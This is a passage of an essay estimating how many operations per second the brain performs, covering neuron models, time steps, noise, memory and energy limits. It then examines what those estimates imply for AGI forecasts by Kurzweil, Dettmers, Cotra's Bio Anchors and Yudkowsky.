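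Another check uses image recognition. An efficient network needs about 10^9 operations to classify one image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching them would take 10^10 FLOP/s. The visual cortex has perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, so scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s. This is surely too low, because the visual cortex also takes part in prediction, movement and learning, and the network makes mistakes that people don't. Carlsmith allows for these differences and treats the comparison as weak evidence that his main range isn't much too low.

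The Landauer limit puts a rough upper bound on the brain's computation. Sandberg calculated in 2016 that, under this limit, a brain using 20 watts can erase at most about 1.6 × 10^22 bits a second. If each useful operation erases at least ten bits, the brain can perform no more than about 10^21 operations a second. Carlsmith finds arguments of this kind persuasive but not conclusive.

He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for the tasks, and puts the chance that they require more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10 per cent. These are personal judgments, and the two figures differ by a factor of a million.

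They also rest heavily on expert opinion. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts but did not try to find a representative sample. He spoke to people who were willing to discuss the subject, were recommended by other experts, or had professional connections to him. He warns that this probably favoured people sympathetic to lower figures. A different sample might not have settled the matter. According to notes published by Open Philanthropy, Adam Marblestone thought it very unlikely that a large number of neuroscientists would ever agree on a figure.

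### Which way do the errors point?

The next table lists the main corrections to Kurzweil's product of 2 × 10^16 and the FLOP/s that each upward correction would add for the whole brain.

| Source of error | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Dendrites | up | 6 × 10^15 for 25 subunits per cortical neuron; about 10^17 to match a detailed model's spikes to the millisecond |
| Chemistry inside neurons | up | from very little to about 10^17 |
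| Learning | up | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Updating silent synapses every ms | up | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Time steps of 0.001 ms | up | about 4 × 10^17 |
| Firing rate | down | Kurzweil's rate is 200 to 2,000 times too high |
| Precision | down | the same number of operations, but simpler ones |
| Several neurons carrying one variable | down | unknown, possibly large |

The upward and downward corrections partly cancel. Replacing Kurzweil's 200 events a second with 0.1 to 1, then adding the neurons' own updates and the low values for dendrites, chemistry and learning, gives a total of about 6 × 10^15 to 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s, somewhat below his figure. With the high values, the total is about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 20 times his. Including the rows for silent synapses and tiny time steps would raise the total further, but a simulation can probably avoid most of that work.

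### How small must the time steps be?

Integrate-and-fire networks can require much smaller time steps than the 1 ms in Izhikevich's counts. Carlsmith cites a 1998 study by Hansel and colleagues, which found that standard methods need very small steps to reproduce how large networks synchronise. He gives 0.001 ms as an example of the step size some conditions require. At that size, a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs 5 million FLOP/s instead of 5,000, and 86 billion of them need 4.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

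*Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, a review of simulation software, describes simulations of one leaky integrate-and-fire neuron that used the same input but time steps of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 ms. Small differences in voltage soon appeared between the simulations. They usually faded, but under strong input they could delay, remove or add a spike. The neuron's long-run statistics hardly changed, but in a network the same small differences could change whether many cells fired together.

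Dou, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Numerical analysis for leaky-integrate-fire networks under Euler-Maruyama* that the model is sensitive to errors when the voltage crosses the threshold. If the voltage is rising slowly at that moment, even a tiny error in it shifts the spike's timing a lot. In the earlier example, with 20 mV of drive and a 15 mV threshold, the voltage is rising by 0.25 mV per millisecond when it reaches the threshold, so an error of 0.1 mV shifts the spike by 0.4 ms. With only 15.5 mV of drive, the voltage is rising a tenth as fast, and the same error shifts the spike by about 4 ms.

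Dou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, errors in smooth averages, such as a firing-rate readout, shrink in proportion to the time step. Fairly coarse steps can therefore be enough for such averages, but simulating synchrony and learning rules that depend on spike timing requires finer ones.

Other remedies take less computation than a thousandfold increase in steps. *On Dynamics of Integrate-and-Fire Neural Networks with Conductance Based Synapses* (2007) reports that Hansel and colleagues proposed a correction that reduces the errors, but had tested it only on networks of identical excitatory neurons. A simulation can also solve the leaky model's equation exactly between inputs, as in the worked example, where finding the threshold crossing at 20·ln 4 ms required no steps.

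Some estimates go further and drop the regular updates. Christiano suggested that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then work out which spikes they would have caused. Sarpeshkar counts one millisecond of Hodgkin-Huxley simulation each time a neuron fires. At one spike a second, that is 1,200 FLOP/s per neuron, a thousandth of the usual figure. It's doubtful that so little computation could track what happens between spikes, but the example shows how much the Hodgkin-Huxley total depends on constant updating.

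*Complexity Theory meets Ordinary Differential Equations* (Fono, Wedlich and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to make the problem much worse. It analyzes the equations that a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron follows before it fires. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, it proves that for some easily calculated inputs, the time a computer needs to calculate the voltage to n binary digits grows faster than any fixed power of n.

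This result has little bearing on estimates for the brain. The proof shows that such inputs exist without identifying one, and the difficulty might arise only after the neuron has fired. Fono and colleagues also acknowledge that the extra computation may be negligible when low accuracy is enough. The result concerns how computation grows with the number of digits required, and a neuron's voltage probably carries only a few meaningful digits.

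### What noise makes unnecessary

A synapse doesn't respond reliably to every spike. According to a textbook Carlsmith cites, the chance that a spike releases neurotransmitter from a single release site ranges from under 10 per cent to over 90 per cent. Ion channels also open and close partly at random. Sandberg argued in 2013 that if thought depended on details finer than this noise, the brain's behavior would be erratic. A task-performance model can therefore ignore differences that are lost in the noise.

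The neuroscientist Christof Koch estimated that neurons can't distinguish changes in variables such as membrane voltage much finer than one part in 100, which is between 6 and 7 bits. Carlsmith also cites a study that found at least 4.7 bits at each synapse, or about 26 distinguishable strengths. A standard floating-point number has 32 bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8 would be enough. Using 8 bits instead of 32 makes each operation simpler and cuts the memory for each value by three quarters, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations.

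Noise also weakens the case for tiny time steps. Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman changed a single spike in a large simulated network, and the whole pattern of firing was different within half a second. If real networks are as sensitive, random events must constantly change the brain's exact sequence of spikes, yet people still recognise faces and finish sentences. A simulation that gets the exact sequence wrong may therefore perform the brain's tasks just as well, provided that its errors resemble the brain's own noise.

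But noise doesn't justify ignoring systematic errors, such as those caused by leaving dendritic spikes out of a model. It also doesn't rule out precise signals, because averaging can recover very fine information from imprecise parts. Neurons in an owl's auditory system respond when a sound reaches one ear less than 10 microseconds before the other. Carlsmith thinks such cases may be rare, or may depend on combining many less precise inputs, but if the whole brain were similarly precise, the estimate would be much higher.

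The brain may even use its noise. Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist, told Carlsmith it was an open question whether the brain controls the randomness of its synapses in complicated ways. Simulating simple randomness takes little computation. If generating a random number takes ten operations, generating one for every synaptic event adds 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

If noise forces the brain to use many neurons for a job that one reliable unit could do, the reduction in computation could be much larger. One study that Carlsmith cites suggests that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. A computer might then track those variables instead of the individual neurons. Carlsmith would investigate this first if he had more time. But animals in experiments usually perform very simple tasks, and their neural activity might be more varied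 in harder ones. Marblestone suggests in the Open Philanthropy notes that the neurons that look redundant may also help the brain learn, even if a trained brain could manage with much less computation.

### Is the function simpler than the mechanism?

Carlsmith puts numbers on the transistor comparison that a reader raised against Dettmers. The V100, a graphics processor, performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles a second, so someone who didn't understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times too high. Carlsmith also cites a real simulation of every transistor in the 6502, an old microprocessor, which took about a million cycles of the host computer for each cycle of the original chip.

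Counting a chip's transistors overestimates how much it computes, because thousands of them work together on a single arithmetic operation. Nobody knows whether the same is true of neurons. A neuron might be one small part of a larger unit, or it might perform many useful operations by itself, in which case counting neurons would give too low an estimate.

Whittington and Dorrell distinguish biological details that *constrain* which algorithms a brain can use from those that only *serve* whatever algorithm it runs. In a computer, the chemical treatment of the silicon is vital but doesn't determine which programs can run, while the amount of memory does. They put the redundancy of ion channels among the details that serve, because it helps neurons work reliably at different temperatures. A program on a digital computer doesn't need that protection, so it could leave the redundancy out, although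 an emulation would have to include it.

Marblestone argues in the Open Philanthropy notes that evolution is another reason to expect neurons to have simple functions. He says the first synapses probably did simple jobs, such as moving part of a jellyfish in response to dopamine. Evolution then had to reuse and recombine them reliably, which would have been difficult if every molecule mattered. But De Schutter told Carlsmith that evolution adds complexity rather than simplifying, and that there are good reasons for the complexity. In his view, many common simplifications have no solid scientific basis, and modellers keep using them out of habit.

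Stephen Larson, who works on OpenWorm, a project to simulate *C. elegans*, thinks very simplified models such as integrate-and-fire neurons are unlikely to be adequate. He recommends using the most conservative estimates while we don't know how much simplification is possible. That makes sense for choosing a computer that is sure to be powerful enough, but it's a poor way to find the most likely figure, because the worst case can always include more chemical detail. Marblestone also doubts that the worm's neurons are the problem, since it is so difficult to find the right parameters for them.

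Dettmers's argument that evolution left little waste has some support elsewhere in biology. Carlsmith cites an estimate that cells use only about ten times the physical minimum energy for the information processing involved in assembling proteins. Neural signalling looks far less efficient. A 1998 study by Laughlin and colleagues estimated that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the minimum. Dividing Sandberg's ceiling by those factors gives very roughly 10^14 to 10^17 bits a second for a 20-watt brain. This suggests that the brain works far below its physical limit, though the result is in bits, not floating-point operations.

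Some experts also argue that neurons exchange too little information to be doing very complicated calculations. Carlsmith supposes that a neuron might receive 10,000 to 100,000 bits a second and send out about 10. He points out that a calculation with small inputs and outputs can still be hard. For example, finding the two prime factors of one number of roughly 800 bits took about 900 years of processor time. Neurons presumably don't do anything like this, but these experts need some further reason to rule out hard calculations.

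Much of the dispute is about the burden of proof. Some experts assume that a simple model is adequate until someone finds a task it can't do, while others assume that a detail matters until someone shows that a model can do without it. Experiments may take a long time to settle this. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, in which they could observe and change everything. The methods found interesting structure but didn't reveal how the chip processes information. So researchers' failure so far to find a simple function in a neural circuit is weak evidence that the circuit doesn't have one.

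### Memory and data movement

A count of operations also leaves out memory and communication, which Zanichelli and colleagues identified as the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains. In one of Izhikevich's large brain simulations, the synaptic strengths would have taken up 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so the program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

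Ten V100 chips can perform 10^15 operations a second, but storing the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic strengths would take between about 3,000 and 31,000 chips. Even at one byte per synapse, the strengths take up 100 to 1,000 terabytes, and each chip has 32 gigabytes of memory. The brain stores its memories in the same synapses that process its signals, whereas a conventional computer has to find each value, fetch it and write it back. Marblestone notes in the Open Philanthropy discussions that these steps could require many additional operations.

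Biological detail can add much more to a simulation's arithmetic than to its memory, or the reverse. Giving each of the brain's 86 billion neurons 25 dendritic subunits could multiply the arithmetic several times over, but would add only about 2 × 10^12 voltages to store, at most about 2 per cent of the number of synapses. Kaplanis and colleagues added 30 variables to each synapse with little increase in running time, but in a simulation of the whole brain those variables would require about 31 times as much memory for the synapses.

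## What difference does the choice of neuron model make to AI forecasts?

Forecasters can turn an estimate of the brain's computation into a date by working out when computers will reach it. Computing power has grown by repeated doubling, so even a very large error in the estimate may shift the date by only a few decades. Dettmers's estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s is about 100,000 times Kurzweil's 10^16, and computers need about 16.6 doublings to get from the lower figure to the higher one. That takes about 17 years at one doubling a year, or 33 years at one every two years.

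Smaller errors matter much less. With corrections for firing rate, dendrites, chemistry and learning, the low and high totals for the brain were about 6 × 10^15 and 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. They differ by a factor of 67, or about six doublings, which would take 6 to 12 years at one to two years per doubling.

### Kurzweil's dates and Dettmers's

According to Dettmers, Kurzweil predicted 2020 for hardware that matches the brain's computing power and 2030 for AI at least as intelligent as people. The second date is later because Kurzweil thought programmers would need fast enough computers before they could develop the software.

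According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), Kurzweil also forecast in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would perform 2 × 10^16 operations a second by 2023. The consumer graphics card that ran the hobbyist's fly simulation in 2026 performs about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a thousandth of that. The card would be faster with less precise arithmetic, and its speed is only a factor of five below Kurzweil's more recent figure of 10^14.

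Dettmers reached the opposite conclusion, that a technological singularity is unlikely this century. He started from Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer by the standard benchmark. That benchmark overstates the performance of large machines because it requires little communication between processors, so he used a more demanding one, on which Tianhe-2 reached 0.58 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Performance would have to double 21 times to reach 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

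He gave a date for each of three growth rates. The table also shows the dates that follow from 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, his total without the unnecessary multiplication. That total is only about five doublings away from Tianhe-2.

| Time per doubling | Dettmers's date for 10^21 | Date for 2.2 × 10^16 |
|---|---|---|
| about 1 year | 2037 | 2020 |
| 1.8 years | 2053 | 2024 |
| 3 years | 2078 | 2031 |

Dettmers attributed the first row to Moore's law. The usual version of that law, in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, would give 2057. He thought the last row was the most realistic, because AI training depends heavily on the connections between computers, and their speed doubles only about every three years. He added that a date beyond 2100 might be close to correct, since his brain figure was a lower bound and AI programs run less efficiently than the benchmark.

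His arguments about hardware were reasonable and don't depend on neuroscience. But even at his slowest growth rate, the corrected brain figure gives 2031, so his conclusion about the century depends on the neuron model.

### What Dettmers has said since

About five years after the post, Dettmers went further and wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be "physically impossible with classical computers". He argued that engineers can't build structures smaller than atoms, that chips can shed only so much heat, and that signals can't travel faster than light. He expected at most another hundredfold gain from hardware, and perhaps a 10- to 100-fold gain from neural networks that are easier to spread over many machines.

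This argument still depends on the high brain figure of 10^21 FLOP/s. A thousandfold improvement on Tianhe-2 would give 5.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is far below that figure but above the high total of 4 × 10^17.

Dettmers's forecast also depends on a demanding definition of AGI as a system that responds as sensibly as a competent person and makes no "silly" mistakes. He said he would largely agree with a fellow forecaster's dates if such mistakes were allowed and the system only had to solve problems better than people on average.

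In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers no longer gave a figure for the brain in FLOP/s. He argued instead that moving data now limits computers more than arithmetic does, that graphics processors stopped improving much in performance for their price around 2018, and that each further step in AI requires exponentially more resources. He expected only one or two more years of gains from larger models, and thought that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau. He also counted physical work as part of AGI.

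Dan Fu, who works on the software that runs AI models on graphics processors, replied to the hardware argument. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he thinks developers use current chips so inefficiently that better software and chip design could improve performance tenfold. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), he said today's models don't yet reflect what the newest hardware can do.

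Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. It dates the change to April 2024, roughly when developers began to build reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The faster progress doesn't refute what Dettmers says about chips, because better training methods can raise scores without better hardware.

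Dettmers thinks AI is useful. In a January 2026 post, *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?*, he writes that AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, should produce more than 90 per cent of code and text. He says that an AI model wrote over 95 per cent of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from his dictated thoughts.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind since Kurzweil's is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, usually called "Bio Anchors". Cotra estimated the computation needed to *train* an AI that could transform the economy, whereas Kurzweil had estimated the computing power needed to run one. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, Cotra's report gave a 10 per cent chance of such an AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

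The brain's computing power, which Cotra put near 10^15 FLOP/s, is one input among several. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Use the brain figure to estimate how large a neural network would have to be.
2. Estimate how many examples a network of that size needs, and multiply to get the total computation for training. The answer depends on whether the network has to learn tasks that take seconds, weeks or years.
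3. Make separate estimates from other biological quantities, such as all the computation that animals' brains performed in the course of evolution.
4. Weight these estimates, or "anchors", by how plausible they seem.
5. Forecast how fast spending on AI will rise, how fast computation will get cheaper, and how fast better algorithms will reduce the amount needed.

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews how the forecast has held up. He finds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the brain anchor, with tasks that take hours to days, would barely change the forecast date.

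The neuron model matters less here than in Kurzweil's method, mainly because the fifth step combines several kinds of growth. Under Cotra's assumptions, *effective* computation, which accounts for better algorithms as well as more hardware, grows by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Alexander cites a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data and found that the real factor was 10.7. The table shows how many years of delay an error in the required computation would cause at each rate.

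| Error in the required computation | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every year | 3.6 times a year | 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67-fold | 12 years | 6 years | 3 years | 2 years |
| 100,000-fold | 33 years | 17 years | 9 years | 5 years |
| 10 billion-fold | 66 years | 33 years | 18 years | 10 years |

The last row is there because an error in the brain figure can enter Cotra's calculation twice. A higher brain figure implies a larger network, which needs more training examples. If the number of examples rises in proportion to network size, a 100,000-fold error in the brain figure becomes a 10 billion-fold error in training computation. The other anchors would reduce the effect on the weighted result, but someone who accepted Dettmers's figure would still get a considerably later date from this method. These delays also assume a constant growth rate, but spending on AI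 can't multiply every year indefinitely.

Cotra's largest error was about the rate of algorithmic progress, not neurons. According to Alexander, she assumed that better algorithms would cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.3 a year, while the measured rate was about 3. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 network fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress for her forecast, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for an AI that doesn't yet exist. She said this was the part of the model she had researched least. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into an updated version of the model, the forecast date moved to 2030.

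If algorithms became 1.3 times as efficient each year, they would take 44 years to make up for a 100,000-fold error in the required computation. At 3 times a year, they would take between 10 and 11 years, even without faster chips or more spending.

Another of Cotra's inputs was an allowance for how much less efficient human designs are than the brain. *Open Thread 422*, also from Alexander's blog, gives it as about 2.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 300, give or take a factor of ten. Cotra based it on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. The reader David Schneider-Joseph objected that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence about the state of AI algorithms in 2020. A factor of 300 is larger than the 67-fold gap between the low and high totals for the brain, so a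 better neuron model would not reduce the larger uncertainty.

### Does a brain figure constrain AI at all?

Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to forecast AI from estimates of the brain's computation, whichever neuron model they use. His essay is an invented conversation with several generations of forecasters, beginning with Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second, and he expected supercomputers of that speed to bring human-level AI by about 2010. Supercomputers had reached that speed by then, but nobody had built human-level AI.

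Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available, which forecasters can plot on a graph;
- how much people know about building minds, which is much harder to measure;
- how much computation AGI takes at each level of knowledge, which is almost completely unknown.

A brain estimate gives the computation used by one design, which evolved without any understanding to guide it. Engineers with a different design might need more or less, and the amount should fall as they learn. Yudkowsky compares the method to noticing that the brain runs on 20 watts and predicting that AGI will arrive in the year when computers can draw 20 watts. People see that this is absurd because they know that brains and chips use energy differently. He argues that brains and chips use computation just as differently, and that people miss this only because they know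 less about how each uses it.

He also gives reasons why AGI could need less computation than the brain. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person does in half a second takes no more than about 100 steps in sequence. The brain compensates by doing a huge number of things in parallel. A chip can perform a billion steps one after another, and a fast sequence of steps can imitate parallel ones, but parallel steps often can't imitate a sequence.

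Yudkowsky wouldn't be astonished to learn that the chemistry behind lasting changes in synapses takes more computation than Moravec allowed. He finds it far less believable that intelligence requires simulating every neurotransmitter molecule, although copying a particular person's brain might require something close to that.

*Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* makes a similar argument from the history of flight, setting imagined early arguments about flying machines beside present ones about AI. One of the present arguments is a friend's objection that neural networks may be too coarse because they leave out glia, the chemistry inside cells and the variety of neurotransmitters. In his 2015 post, Dettmers had granted that the comparison with aeroplanes had some truth and that AI needn't copy every detail of the brain, but he asked where to draw the line. That depends on what other designs can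 do, so nobody can answer it by studying the brain alone.

Alexander replies that the method has worked better than Yudkowsky predicted, because progress since 2020 has come from more computation and steadily better algorithms. Yudkowsky had expected some new approach to make such calculations irrelevant, but as of February 2026 Alexander saw no change that large. He thinks a model that gives a date of 2030 once its growth rates are corrected can't have been worthless.

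*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* answers that the hard part is estimating how much computation AGI needs, and that Cotra got that estimate badly wrong. It notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, praised her model but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates.

The record since 2020 supports Cotra's belief that progress would be smooth enough to measure, but it doesn't yet test her figure for the computation AGI needs. The date of 2030 depends on that figure as well as on the growth rates. The rapid improvement in algorithms supports Yudkowsky's claim that the requirement changes with knowledge. He had also criticised Cotra's assumed rate of algorithmic improvement, which turned out to be too low. He argued that if algorithms improved that slowly, the methods of 2006 should have been able to match any AI of 2021 with only about 50 times as much computation,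 which he found hard to believe.

### A lifetime of brain activity and a training run

AI systems now do enough skilled work to allow a rough test of the higher estimates. In thirty years, or about 10^9 seconds, a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform 10^24 operations. Alexander writes that GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. According to Crox's review, the computation available for training grows 3.6 times a year, not counting better algorithms. Six years at that rate gives about 2 × 10^26 operations for a leading model of 2026, though particular models may have used considerably more or less.

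| Brain estimate | Operations in 30 years | Compared with 2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s, Cotra's approximate figure | 10^24 | a two-hundredth |
| 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, the high total | 4 × 10^26 | twice |
| 10^21 FLOP/s, Dettmers | 10^30 | 5,000 times |

In training, a language model reads far more text than anyone could in 30 years, while a person also learns to see, move and deal with other people. A person's brain also benefits from evolution, whereas a language model usually starts training from random numbers. These differences could account for a factor of a few hundred in either direction, though a factor of 5,000 would be harder to explain. We therefore can't use the comparison to choose between 10^15 and 10^17.

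Running a model takes far less computation than training it. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (January 2026), Dettmers describes a programming agent with 32 billion parameters that his team trained on a small number of graphics processors. If the agent produces 50 words or pieces of words a second, and each one requires one multiply-add per parameter, it needs about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s. That is about 1/300 of the brain's computation if the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s. The agent is weaker than the leading models and much narrower in its abilities than a person, but it can find and fix bugs in large programs.

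The best AI models do a good deal of professional work. In February 2026, Alexander wrote, based on measurements by the evaluation group METR, that AI systems could do tasks that take people hours and would soon do tasks that take a day. On The MAD Podcast, Fu said that agents could already help write low-level programs for graphics processors, which he considers some of the hardest work in programming.

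The units in these networks are even simpler than integrate-and-fire neurons, with no spikes, dendrites or slow chemistry. Much expert work can therefore be done without simulating dendrites and with far less than 10^21 FLOP/s. This supports Kurzweil's argument for functional simulation, although the networks' designers didn't follow his plan of learning the methods from the brain.

An AI model's success at programming is almost no evidence of how much the brain computes, and it is not evidence that dendrites are simple. Dettmers could be right about the brain and still wrong about AI if the brain needs a great deal of computation for something that a different design does with much less.

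Current models also don't match every human ability. In the July 2026 episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, Rob Wiblin says that models still struggle with complex tasks in the real world. He describes attempts to measure the problem, including a real café and a shop where AI managers handle staff, suppliers and official paperwork. He considers the gap between tidy test problems and messy work one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

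The abilities that AI models still lack may be the ones that need the extra computation implied by the higher brain estimates, but the models' difficulty with messy work has other plausible causes, such as too little training on long, untidy projects. The obstacles can also be ordinary. Dettmers, for example, spent more than 100 hours building an agent to handle his email, then timed himself and found that he was faster without it. The agent could sort messages and draft replies, but he still had to read and correct everything it wrote.
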